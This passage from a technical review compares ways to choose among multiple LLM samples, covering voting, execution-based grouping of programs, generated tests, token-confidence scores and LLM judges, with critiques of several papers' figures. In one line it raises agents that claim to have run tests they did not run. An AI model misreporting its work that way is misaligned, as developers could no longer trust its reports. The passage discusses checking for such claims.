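*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports much smaller gains. Mehta used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer combines facts from two passages. The agent had tools to search titles, read a text, and submit an answer. Each of four models attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

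The table compares a vote with a filter that answers only when all three runs agree. The last column, which can be calculated from the others, shows the vote's accuracy on the questions the filter leaves unanswered.

| Model | Single run | Vote over 3 | Vote over 10 | Questions where all 3 agree | Accuracy on those | Vote's accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 62% |
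| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 70% |

Voting over three runs gained between 0.1 and 2.0 points. If each run had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, three votes would be right at least $3(0.8)^2 - 2(0.8)^3 = 89.6\%$ of the time. A gain below one point means that runs answer most questions either nearly always correctly or nearly always incorrectly.

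The filter did better for three of the four models, with accuracy 6 to 14 points above a single run. It doesn't correct any answers, because when all three runs agree, the first run alone would have given the same answer. All of the improvement comes from skipping harder questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the vote would have been right on about 73% of the skipped questions. The filter is useful if a person can take over those questions, but it can't replace a selector that must always return an answer.

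Mehta attributes the weak votes to early wrong actions, such as searching for the wrong person, which commit the agent to a wrong path. Such a mistake would defeat a vote only if different runs made the same one. There is some evidence that they do. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% for Llama, which gained more from voting. The role of the early steps is less clear, because agreement among runs on their second action was close to chance at predicting whether the vote would be right (AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60).

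The rule for deciding which answers count as the same may also have made voting less accurate. Mehta's agreement score counts only identical answers as matching, but an answer is marked correct if it contains the reference answer or is contained in it. Under exact matching, Claude's accuracy would be 43.6% instead of 81.5%, so many of its correct answers were worded differently from the reference. If they also differed from each other, voting on identical text would have split the votes among them.

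I don't think the 0–2 point gain is a general limit for agents, because the gains on BrowseComp were larger. HotpotQA is an easier benchmark, where single runs were already right more than 70% of the time, and most of the comparisons used only three runs. The study also covers 50 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but for those it compares the length and variability of the runs and doesn't test voting on the patches.

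### A "majority vote" that needs the answer key

Li and colleagues report majority voting on coding tasks as part of their benchmark, General AgentBench. The procedure is not a selector:

1. Run the agent K times on a task.
2. Run the benchmark's test suite on the code from each run.
3. Mark the task as solved if most of the runs pass.

This rule needs the test suite, which is the label, so nobody could use it to choose a patch without labels. It also doesn't select a patch. The score measures how many tasks the agent solves in more than half of its attempts. If three of five patches pass, the task counts as solved, although a developer without the tests would have no way to tell which three are good. A task with only two passing patches counts as failed, although a good selector could have picked one of them.

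The published figures don't quite fit the rule either. If at least two of three runs pass, then any two of those three include at least one that passes, so the "majority" score can't be higher than pass@2 on the same runs. Yet it is higher for three of the five models. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, has a "majority" score of 34.4% and a pass@2 of 31.5%. Either the two scores come from different sets of runs, or the calculation differs from the description.

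General AgentBench applies the same pass-or-fail rule to τ²-Bench. For MCP-Bench, another set of tool-use tasks, it averages the scores of the K runs, which gives the expected score of choosing one run at random.

Only the search and reasoning tasks involve a real count, in which a language model groups answers that mean the same thing and returns the answer from the largest group. Using four runs instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 to 7.9 points on search and by 2.9 to 17.7 points on reasoning, but some of that gain may not come from counting. The instructions break ties in favour of the answer that appears first, so with two runs the procedure should always return the first answer, and accuracy should not improve. Yet on search, all five models scored higher with two runs than with one, by up to 7.0 points. The grouping model may have acted partly as a judge, choosing real answers over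 failed ones.

When a paper reports voting on code, it helps to check its equivalence rule, which determines which programs count as the same answer. If the votes are for "pass" and "fail", the result is not evidence of how well voting chooses an answer without labels.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, replaced exact equivalence with a test a computer can run. Two programs count as equivalent if they return the same outputs on a few chosen inputs. The test doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

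1. Sample N programs.
2. Run each program on every test input, with a limit on time and memory.
3. For each pair of programs, record a loss of 0 if all their outputs match and 1 otherwise. A program that crashes matches nothing, including other programs that crash.
4. Add up each program's losses against all the others and return the program with the lowest total.
5. If several programs tie, return the one to which the model gave the highest probability.

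In symbols, with $\mathcal P$ for the set of programs and $\ell$ for the loss, the choice is

$$\hat p = \arg\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\sum_{p'\in\mathcal P}\ell(p,p').$$

This is an instance of minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from speech and translation research that picks the output with the lowest expected error, using the other samples as stand-ins for the truth. A program in a group of $g$ matching programs disagrees with the other $N-g$, so programs in the largest group have the lowest total under this loss. The rule is therefore majority voting on the programs' behaviour instead of their text. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) show in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that several other selection methods are also special cases of minimum Bayes risk decoding.

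Shi and colleagues tested the rule on programs from Codex, running each program on a single input. On Spider, where the model turns questions into database queries, the query selected from 25 samples was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 48.5% for a single sample and 50.8% for greedy decoding. Other selection rules also improved a lot when applied only to programs that ran, so part of the benefit comes from removing programs that don't run.

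AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, applied the idea to much larger pools. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes these steps:

1. Draw up to a million programs for a problem.
2. Discard those that fail the example tests in the problem statement. This removes about 99%, but can still leave tens of thousands.
3. Use a second model, trained for the purpose, to write new test inputs.
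4. Run the remaining programs on these inputs and group those with the same outputs.
5. Submit one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to ten submissions.

Starting with the largest group worked best. The researchers suggest this is because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

For AlphaCode's largest model, grouping programs that do the same thing raised the share of test problems solved from 15.6% to 16.4% with 1,000 samples, and from 27.7% to 29.6% with 100,000. On the validation problems, the gains were between 2.3 and 4.1 percentage points. A problem counts as solved if any of ten submissions passes the hidden tests. Part of the gain comes from avoiding equivalent submissions, which doesn't help a developer who can return only one program.

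### Six programs and three inputs

An invented task shows how grouping works and how it can fail. The task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, or None if there isn't one. For the three inputs below, the correct outputs are 7, 3 and None.

| Program | Method | [4, 9, 7] | [5, 5, 3] | [8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts from high to low and takes the second item | 7 | 5 | None |
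| 2 | Asks a library for the two largest items and takes the smaller | 7 | 5 | None |
| 3 | Removes one copy of the largest item, then takes the largest left | 7 | 5 | None |
| 4 | Removes duplicates, sorts, takes the second item | 7 | 3 | None |
| 5 | Scans the list once, tracking the two largest distinct values | 7 | 3 | None |
| 6 | Like program 4, but doesn't check the length of the list | 7 | 3 | crash |

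Text matching would treat all six programs as different. Running them gives three groups: programs 1 to 3, programs 4 and 5, and program 6. The first group wins with three votes. In terms of the loss, each program in that group disagrees with three others, while programs 4 and 5 each disagree with four.

The winning group is wrong because all three programs don't account for the largest value appearing twice. They share no code, but all are based on the same natural misreading of the task.

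Better test inputs distinguish programs more finely, but the vote still fails when the largest group is wrong. With only the first input, all six programs land in one group, and a random pick from it has a two in six chance of being correct. Adding the third input removes program 6 from the group and raises the chance to two in five. Adding the second input, the only one that exposes the bug, lowers the chance to zero because it separates the correct programs from a larger group of wrong ones.

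Fine distinctions can also split correct programs into different groups. If the task doesn't say how to handle an empty list and a generated input is an empty list, some correct programs may return None while others crash. The AlphaCode paper reports that even invalid inputs can be useful for grouping. Programs with different bugs often respond to them differently, but correct programs may too, which can break up a correct group that would have won. Valid inputs can have the same effect when a problem has several acceptable outputs, such as "return any shortest route".

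Running the candidates also has practical limits. A program whose output depends on the time or on random numbers may give different results each time it runs. Other code is unsafe or awkward to run, so Shi and colleagues compared operating system commands by how much their text overlapped instead of executing them. They also tried text comparison on the other datasets, choosing the program most similar to the rest. This worked fairly well, though it was less accurate than execution where the programs could run.

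### Generated tests

A test input shows only that two programs differ. A full test also has an expected output, so it can show which of them is wrong. *CodeT* (2022) asks the model to write such tests and then looks for agreement between programs and tests:

1. Sample N programs for the task.
2. Sample tests separately, each with an input and an expected output.
3. Run every program on every test and record which ones it passes.
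4. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. Score each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass.
6. Return any program from the group with the highest score.

Suppose the model writes four correct tests for the task above, which expect 7 for [4, 9, 7], 3 for [5, 5, 3], None for [8] and None for [2, 2]. Programs 1 to 3 pass two of the tests, so their group scores $3\times2=6$. Programs 4 and 5 pass all four, so their group scores $2\times4=8$. Program 6 passes two and scores 2. The correct group now has the highest score, although the group of programs 1 to 3 is larger.

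But the same model writes the tests and the programs. If it misreads the task in the tests too, they will list 5 as the expected output for [5, 5, 3] and 2 for [2, 2]. Programs 1 to 3 then pass every test and score 12, while programs 4 and 5 score only 4. Generated tests help only to the extent that the model makes different mistakes in them than in the programs.

*CodeT* states this as two assumptions: the model samples programs and tests independently, and two wrong programs rarely pass the same set of tests by chance. Independent sampling is easy, but it doesn't make the errors independent, because every sample comes from the same model, given the same ambiguous sentence.

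Generated tests can bring only modest gains. In Hu's LiveCodeBench experiment, they helped much less than public tests. They can also require a lot of extra computation. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026), which used CodeT as a baseline, allowed it up to 500 generated tests per problem on a set of short functions but only up to 100 on LiveCodeBench, because tests for the longer problems took much more computation to generate.

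Two other papers try to improve the tests themselves. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies CodeT's agreement check in reverse, comparing generated tests against a pool of generated programs and discarding the tests that look invalid. *DuET* (2026) predicts the expected output for a given test input. It runs generated programs on the input, has a language model work through pseudocode for the same task, and takes a weighted vote over the resulting outputs. Both methods still depend on the programs being right more often than they share an error.

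*DuET*'s vote also shows how to avoid deciding whether two programs are equivalent. When only one input matters, a developer can run the programs on it and count the outputs, which are short answers. Moghe and Chin (2026) work in this setting in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*. Each ARC task gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must predict the result for a new grid. Their system writes up to five programs, ranks them by accuracy on the example pairs, merges those that produce the same output for the new grid, and submits the top two predictions. It solved 57.5% of 400 tasks.

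Moghe and Chin estimate that this ranking achieves about 95% of the score that a perfect choice among the candidates would. That figure is a share of the perfect score, not of the possible gain over random choice, but it supports their conclusion that better ranking could add little. They instead changed how the system produces candidates, and its score rose to 67.25%. The method relies on example pairs that are part of the task, like public tests, so it can't be used for requests without examples.

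Letting tests or executed code overrule the most common answer can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and average accuracy doesn't show how many. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. For answers computed by executed programs, changing how much agreement was required to override the vote led to similar gains in accuracy but different numbers of regressions. Ten rescues and two regressions add eight right answers overall, as do thirty rescues and twenty-two regressions.

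### Patches and free text

Patches are often difficult to compare by execution, because the developer first has to get the repository running and then find inputs that reach the changed code. Agentless, a 2024 system for repairing software, compares their text after removing superficial differences:

1. Apply each candidate patch to a copy of the code.
2. Parse the original and the changed files and write both out in a standard format, without comments.
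3. Compute the difference between the two standardised versions.
4. Count identical differences and return a patch from the largest group.

Agentless first filters the patches using the repository's existing tests and generated tests meant to reproduce the bug, then votes among the remaining patches.

This catches patches that differ only in spacing or comments, but it misses most other kinds of equivalence. If a function crashes on an empty value, one correct patch may add a check inside the function and another may add it where the program calls the function, and these count as different answers. The vote therefore works best for small bugs with one obvious fix. For a larger change, every patch can easily end up in its own group.

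One could also apply CodeT's rule to patches and group them by the tests they pass. This only works if some candidates pass different tests from others. If they all pass every existing test, they form a single group, and the choice within it is random again.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) uses a language model to compare outputs that a program can neither run nor normalise. The developer samples several responses, puts them all into one prompt, and asks the model to select the most consistent one. This requires neither an explicit equivalence rule nor exact matches between responses. For instance, when a question asks for a list, each response may contain a different set of items. In one of the paper's examples, the model chose the list whose items appeared most often in the other responses.

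The paper also applies the method to code without running it. In Kang and colleagues' LiveCodeBench tests, it helped the small Llama model less than the stronger Qwen model. The model has to infer from the text whether two programs do the same thing, and the weaker model was probably worse at that.

Even a perfect comparison would only find the most typical response, so the method fails, as a vote does, when the responses share an error. It is also harder to check than a vote, because the developer sees only the model's choice and has no tally to inspect. The model may have picked a response because it was well written or came first in the prompt.

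*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) also raises the problem of bias and adds that the long new prompt makes the method slow, because the model can't reuse the computation from writing the responses. Its alternative appends a few trained tokens to each response, uses them to compute a numerical summary, and selects a response by comparing the summaries. This makes the comparison automatic again, but someone has to train the tokens first.

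Length is a bigger obstacle for agents. Lee and colleagues point out that a single trajectory can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so eight of them don't fit into one prompt. A developer could include just the final outputs, but that would leave out the searches and test results that might show why two runs disagree.

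## Confidence scores on coding and agent tasks

A model computes next-token probabilities for everything it writes, so a confidence score can rank patches or customer-service conversations when majority voting fails because no two samples match. This ranking helps only if successful samples tend to score higher than failed ones for the same task, and on agent tasks they often don't.

### What changes in an agent run

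An agent's trajectory includes text the model didn't write, such as search results, error messages and customers' replies. A developer has to leave this text out of the average or decide what its probabilities mean. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three sources for the probabilities of a simulated customer's messages: the model playing the customer, the agent's model as it reads them, and a third model. With a real customer, only the last two are available.

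Tool calls are highly predictable. Once a model starts a call to a refund function, for example, the required format determines most of the brackets and field names, and the model copies the order number from earlier in the conversation. These tokens have probabilities near 1 whether or not the customer is entitled to a refund.

This can mislead a selector. Suppose run A has 1,000 tokens, of which 300 are formulaic and score 20 each, while the other 700 score 12 each. Its average is 14.4. Run B also has 1,000 tokens, but it makes more tool calls, so 600 are formulaic and score 20 each. Its other 400 tokens score 11 each, and its average is 16.4. A selector that picks the highest average would choose run B, even though the model was less confident in that run's non-formulaic tokens.

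An early mistake can also fail to show up in the later probabilities. In a maths solution, a wrong step may lead to an equation that doesn't work out. But an agent that opens the wrong customer's order gets back a normal record, and every later step can follow sensibly from it.

### Self-certainty on code and customer service

Zhao and colleagues compared several selectors on five open-weight models. They drew 32 samples per task on two coding benchmarks and 64 on τ²-Bench, graded the samples once, and stored the results. Every selector that ranks samples then chose from the same pool, so differences between them can't come from one having better samples.

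The coding benchmarks were LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 practical programming tasks involving 139 software libraries. The agent benchmark was a set of 100 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The table shows the accuracy of choosing by self-certainty minus pass@1, in percentage points.

| Model | τ²-Bench | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
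|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | −2.5 | +0.7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | −7.9 | +6.3 | +2.3 |
| QwQ-32B | −3.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| Ministral-3-14B | −4.5 | −4.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +2.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Average | −3.2 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

On code, self-certainty was slightly better than picking at random. The average gain on BigCodeBench depends on one model, Qwen3-14B, and would be −1.1 without it. The gain on LiveCodeBench is smaller than the three to four points that Kang and colleagues found with 64 samples from two older models.

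On τ²-Bench, self-certainty did worse than a random pick for four of the five models. Each task is worth a full point, so the smaller differences could be chance, but self-certainty showed no clear gain that would justify paying for 64 runs. A single greedy run averaged 2.0 points above pass@1 and matched or beat the choice by self-certainty for all five models.

Zhao and colleagues also tested two scores from DeepConf, Fu and colleagues' method for filtering samples before a vote. One averages confidence over the last part of the sample, and the other uses the window where confidence is lowest. Zhao and colleagues could not hold a vote on these tasks, so they returned the sample with the highest score, a use DeepConf wasn't designed for.

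Both scores fell below pass@1 on τ²-Bench for all five models, by an average of 4.4 points for the last part and 3.8 for the lowest window. The losses were much larger for two of the three bigger models that Zhao and colleagues tested on the same tasks. They did not report self-certainty for these models.

| Selector | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen3-Coder-Next | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 58.5% | 20.1% | 66.1% |
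| One greedy run | 56.0% | 27.0% | 65.0% |
| Highest confidence in last part | 50.0% | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| Highest confidence in lowest window | 53.0% | 9.0% | 48.0% |
| Lowest centroid | 65.0% | 27.0% | 73.0% |

Choosing the MiniMax-M2.5 run with the highest confidence in its last part gave a successful run only 32% of the time, compared with about 66% for a random choice. Choosing the run with the lowest confidence might not help, since those runs may be failures too.

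Zhao and colleagues do not describe the runs that these scores picked. The runs may have broken down into repetition, which makes text very predictable. On maths problems, Kang and colleagues found that perplexity gave its best scores disproportionately to samples without an answer, many of which had stopped early or become repetitive. Self-certainty gave such samples low scores, so it may avoid some of these failures. Alternatively, many failed runs may end with a standard closing message, such as an apology or a transfer to a human colleague.

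### Choosing by where the uncertainty falls

The last row of the table shows Lowest Centroid, Zhao and colleagues' own method. It considers where in a sample the model was uncertain, rather than how confident the model was overall. They argue that uncertainty near the start can be useful exploration, while uncertainty near the end suggests that the model never settled on a solution.

The method works as follows:

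1. Compute the entropy at every token from the ten most probable next tokens.
2. Start a "high entropy phase" at a token whose entropy is in the top 1%.
3. End the phase once two tokens in a row have entropy in the bottom 80%.
4. Treat the number of tokens in each phase as its mass and its midpoint as its position.
5. Compute the average position, weighted by mass, and divide it by the length of the sample.
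6. Discard samples whose result is far from the average for the pool, and return the remaining sample with the lowest result.

For a sample of $L$ tokens in which phase $n$ has mass $m_n$ and midpoint $p_n$, the centroid is

$$C = \frac{\sum_n m_n\,p_n}{L\,\sum_n m_n}.$$

Suppose two samples have 1,000 tokens each. In sample A the phases cover tokens 101–140, 301–320 and 801–810, so their masses are 40, 20 and 10 and their midpoints are 120.5, 310.5 and 805.5. The centroid is

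$$C_A = \frac{40(120.5) + 20(310.5) + 10(805.5)}{1000 \times 70} \approx 0.27.$$

The long phase comes last in sample B, whose phases cover tokens 101–110, 301–320 and 801–840, which gives a centroid of about 0.57. Both samples have 70 tokens in high-entropy phases, so a score that only counted such tokens would rate them equally, but Lowest Centroid picks sample A.

A third sample might have high uncertainty only at tokens 11–20 and then repeat one sentence until it reaches the token limit. Its centroid is about 0.02, the lowest of the three, although the sample is useless. Step 6 is meant to remove such samples.

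The thresholds in steps 2 and 3 are percentiles computed separately for each sample, because typical entropy differs between models and problems. As a result, the centroid contains almost no information about overall confidence. If one sample had twice the entropy of another at every token, both would have the same centroid.

The next table gives the average difference from pass@1 over the five main models, in percentage points.

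| Selector | τ²-Bench | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy run | +2.0 | +1.2 | −2.1 |
| Highest self-certainty | −3.2 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Highest confidence in last part | −4.4 | +0.2 | +1.9 |
| Highest confidence in lowest window | −3.8 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Lowest centroid | +6.8 | +2.4 | +2.3 |

Lowest Centroid beat pass@1 for every model on all six of the paper's benchmarks, which cover maths and logic as well as code. In the paper's plots, its accuracy kept rising as samples were added. But its advantage on code is small. Self-certainty beat it in three of the ten coding comparisons, and on BigCodeBench a single greedy run beat Lowest Centroid with 32 samples for three of the five models.

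The team that invented Lowest Centroid also ran the comparison, so the details of the test matter. The paper describes the outlier filter only as part of Lowest Centroid. If the other scores had no such filter, they may have lost some comparisons because they selected broken runs that a simple check would have removed. Zhao and colleagues report that filtering changed accuracy by less than one point for most models. But in their results, the change was that small for only 10 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark, and it reached 3.15 points for Ministral-3-14B on LiveCodeBench. They did not report the filter's effect on τ²-Bench, where Lowest Centroid had by far its largest advantage over the other scores.

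Using every token's raw entropy as its mass, instead of counting only tokens inside phases, lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on average. Lowest Centroid's average gain over pass@1 across all six benchmarks was 5.3 points, so if the two averages cover roughly the same tests, the raw version did no better than a random pick. This complicates the explanation, because the position of the uncertainty then seems to help only after the thresholds have removed most tokens from the calculation.

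For short answers, Lowest Centroid and majority voting were about equally accurate. The table shows their average accuracy over the five models on three benchmarks: AIME 2025, Minerva Math (university-level science and maths problems) and SynLogic (logic puzzles).

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Lowest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 63.9% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Minerva Math | 50.2% | 52.8% | 52.3% |
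| SynLogic | 43.7% | 50.8% | 50.4% |

Lowest Centroid beat voting in seven of the fifteen comparisons, lost in six, and tied in two. This is a good result for a method that never compares answers, but it doesn't justify replacing voting where voting is possible.

### Scoring one action at a time

An earlier method, from *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), measures confidence in each action instead of the whole trajectory. At each step, it samples several possible next actions, scores each one by the probabilities of its tokens, and carries out only the one with the highest score.

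The method was introduced because equivalent actions, such as the commands "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl", often don't match as text. With five samples per request, 86% of requests for a Bash command had no single majority action.

Choosing between actions avoids several problems with choosing between whole trajectories. The candidates all follow the same history, so text from the environment and differences in the number of earlier steps can't affect the ranking. The agent also carries out only one trajectory in the real environment, which matters if its actions send emails or issue refunds. But if the agent is already working on the wrong order, the method can only choose the most probable way to continue.

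Wang and colleagues tested the method with CodeLlama-34B on Bash commands, a simulated online shop (WebShop) and a text game about household chores (ALFWorld). The figures are success rates averaged over three repetitions.

| Method | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 27.1% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Majority vote over 10 actions | 28.7% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| Most probable of 5 actions | 28.2% | 24.0% | 22.7% |
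| Most probable of 10 actions | 30.0% | 24.6% | 25.2% |

Choosing the most probable of ten actions beat voting by 1.3, 6.6 and 4.7 points. The standard deviation between repetitions ranged from 1.7 to 5.3 points, so the gain on Bash may be chance. WebShop had only 50 requests, so its 6.6-point gain is equivalent to about three requests.

The comparison doesn't include a random choice among the sampled actions, so the gain from selection itself is unknown. The method also needed some labels, because Wang and colleagues used success rates on separate development tasks to choose how to combine an action's token probabilities. They chose the mean for Bash and ALFWorld and the minimum for WebShop.

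They also used small open-weight models to score actions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which didn't give full access to their probabilities. For GPT-4, this beat voting by 4 points on WebShop and 1.8 on Bash. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked less well, reaching 27.6% with ten samples on Bash, compared with 30.0% for token probabilities.

### Tests by other teams

The best result for confidence on agent tasks comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who did not invent the score. In *Klear-AgentForge*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for tool use and coding and compared ways to choose among its trajectories. They tried majority voting, average log-probability, a knockout tournament judged by a language model, and the top-k version of self-certainty, which typically used the 100 most probable tokens at each position.

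The top-k score gave the largest and steadiest improvement. On BFCL v3, a benchmark for calling software functions, it reached 76.7% with 16 samples, compared with 71.5% for the model's main result. On SWE-bench Verified it reached 45.2% with eight samples, compared with 39.4%. The main results may differ from the average accuracy of the sampled pools, so the gains over a random pick could be somewhat larger or smaller than five to six points. The top-k score remained clearly below pass@N on both benchmarks.

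They also tried scoring trajectories on the multi-turn part of BFCL v3 by the model's confidence in the tokens of the environment's responses. Selection reached 49.3% this way and 52.0% with only the model's own tokens, so leaving out the environment's text worked better, at least for this model.

Differences between the benchmarks may explain why these results seem to contradict those on τ²-Bench. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested several confidence scores on both τ²-Bench and a later version of BFCL. One score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each action and averages the products over the run. Across five models, its AUROC for predicting success averages 0.61 on BFCL and 0.47 on the three parts of τ²-Bench.

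The 0.47 on τ²-Bench comes from comparing runs of different tasks, which is usually the easier test, so it is a bad sign for confidence scores on that benchmark. However, the estimates are rough, with typical margins of about 0.10 for one model on one dataset.

How a developer combines scores across turns can matter more than which score they use. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, the same token probabilities gave 0.23 when Bouchard and Chauhan used only the first action and 0.73 when they averaged over all actions. A developer without labels could not have known which method to use. Agreement between repeated runs often predicted success better than token probabilities did, particularly when a language model judged whether two runs had reached the same outcome.

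Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found similarly weak results for average log-probability. They tested three coding models on interactive Bash, database and Python tasks, with one greedy run per task. The AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 and averaged 0.55.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a different internal signal for SWE-bench Verified in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. Chen and colleagues recorded which experts were active each time the model switched from thinking to acting. They then chose the run whose record was most similar to those of its four nearest neighbours, which is in effect a vote on the model's internal state.

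| Model | Random choice of 16 | Choice by expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 49.2% | 51.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.3% | 44.2% |

The ceilings for the first two models were 69.8% and 75.8%, so the method recovered only about 11% and 12% of the available gain.

Adding a confidence filter to this method changed accuracy on LiveCodeBench by +0.8, −0.6, +0.9 and +2.1 points for four groups of models. The filter kept only the more confident half of the samples before they were checked for agreement.

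Their analysis also shows that in many tests of selectors on code, a confidence score can look useful merely because it avoids unfinished programs. In a variant that used the end of the model's thinking as its reference point, selection beat a random pick by 5.5 points. But a random pick from only the samples that reached that point within the token limit would have gained 3.7 of those points.

### Why confident runs fail

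Several explanations could account for the losses on agent tasks, and researchers have tested them to different degrees.

If failed runs were systematically shorter or longer, a confidence score could identify them through length alone. On SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues found almost no relation within a task between success and the number of experts active over the run, which grows with its length. Their best selector based only on the number of steps changed accuracy by −3.9, +0.8 and +0.5 points on tasks where some runs passed and others failed. Length therefore explains little on this benchmark, but customer-service runs may be different.

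The evidence that formulaic text makes confidence scores less reliable is indirect. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only tool calls and messages to the user, leaving out the reasoning, and the scores were still unreliable. That would be expected if tool calls are the most formulaic part of a run, but Bouchard and Chauhan did not test the reasoning alone for comparison.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use a score that should largely cancel out such text. They compare a model $\pi$, trained by reinforcement learning, with an earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each token $a$ that follows the text $s$ scores

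$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

A closing bracket that both versions consider almost certain scores about zero. A token that training made more probable scores above zero.

Oh and colleagues report that this score beat confidence-based methods when choosing among eight runs on four agent benchmarks. This fits the idea that formulaic text is part of the problem, but the new score also differs from confidence in other ways. They also chose the best way to combine the token scores separately for each task, which gives their method an advantage that a developer without labels would not have.

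*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that failed runs look normal on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The models' stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.72, while a method that draws on retrieved experience reached 0.86. Stated confidence differs from token probability, but both depend on the model detecting that something went wrong. Kim and Kim's evidence that confidence mostly measures fluency comes only from reasoning problems, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true for agent tasks.

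The model's internal activations may still contain signs of failure. Mammen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations at each action except the final "submit" step. The classifier separated successful from failed runs with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for log-probability. However, it needed labelled runs for training, and it may have learned to recognise difficult tasks rather than bad runs of the same task.

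When uncertainty occurs in a run may also matter. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long agent runs. But uncertainty at the end is not always a good predictor either. On τ²-Bench, the DeepConf score for the last part of the run performed worst. The last step usually contains the answer in a search task, but it may only be a polite goodbye in a customer-service task.

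Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning concentrate probability on the kinds of text that training rewarded, so confidence partly reflects the training instead of the quality of the sample. This can hurt selection only if it changes the order of the candidates, since raising every sample's score by the same amount would leave the choice unchanged. Confidence still worked well on trajectories from *Klear-AgentForge*, a model that had both kinds of training, so such training doesn't always make the score useless.

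Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. A direct test would score the same agent runs with a model before and after reinforcement learning, then check which scores more often rank successful runs above failed ones for the same task. The pairs of models that Oh and colleagues used are public, so other researchers could run this test without training anything.

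## Asking a model to judge the candidates

A judge is a language model that reads the finished sample. Unlike a vote or a confidence score, it can consider whether a patch addresses the bug or whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run.

### Three ways to ask

A developer can ask the judge to score a single candidate, choose the better of two, or choose the best from the whole list. These methods require very different numbers of calls.

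| Request | Calls for N candidates | Calls for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Score each candidate | N | 8 |
| Compare two, keep the winner, compare it with the next | N − 1 | 7 |
| Compare every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Choose from a list | 1 | 1 |

Repeating each judge call to reduce noise multiplies the total number of calls. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), for example, uses a trained judge to choose actions for agents that operate in physical or simulated spaces. The judge gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each proposed action, and the agent carries out the action with the highest share of yes verdicts.

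Having the model choose from a list takes the fewest model calls, but every candidate has to fit into one prompt. Universal self-consistency works the same way, except that the model picks the most typical response instead of the best one.

Comparing candidates in pairs tends to work better than scoring each one separately. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same benchmarks. On AIME, scoring raised accuracy from 71.5% to 83.3%, while a method based on comparing pairs reached 86.0%. On problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, scoring raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.5%, and comparing raised it to 73.3%. The difference was small on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, where scoring reached 29.7% and comparing reached 31.0%. Comparing used three times as many model calls, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

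The developer also has to decide what to show the judge. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), a judge chooses among three runs of an agent. For search tasks, it receives the question and the three final answers. For one set of software repairs, it receives the three patches. For command-line tasks, which have no separate patch to extract, it receives the complete trajectories. Final answers and patches are much shorter than trajectories, but a judge that receives only a final answer can't check the evidence behind it.

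A judge is label-free if it chooses without access to an answer key or hidden test results for the task. It may still have been trained on labels from other tasks, and it may be more capable than the model that wrote the candidates. If the judge is much stronger, a developer should consider using it to do the task instead.

### Agents choosing among their own runs

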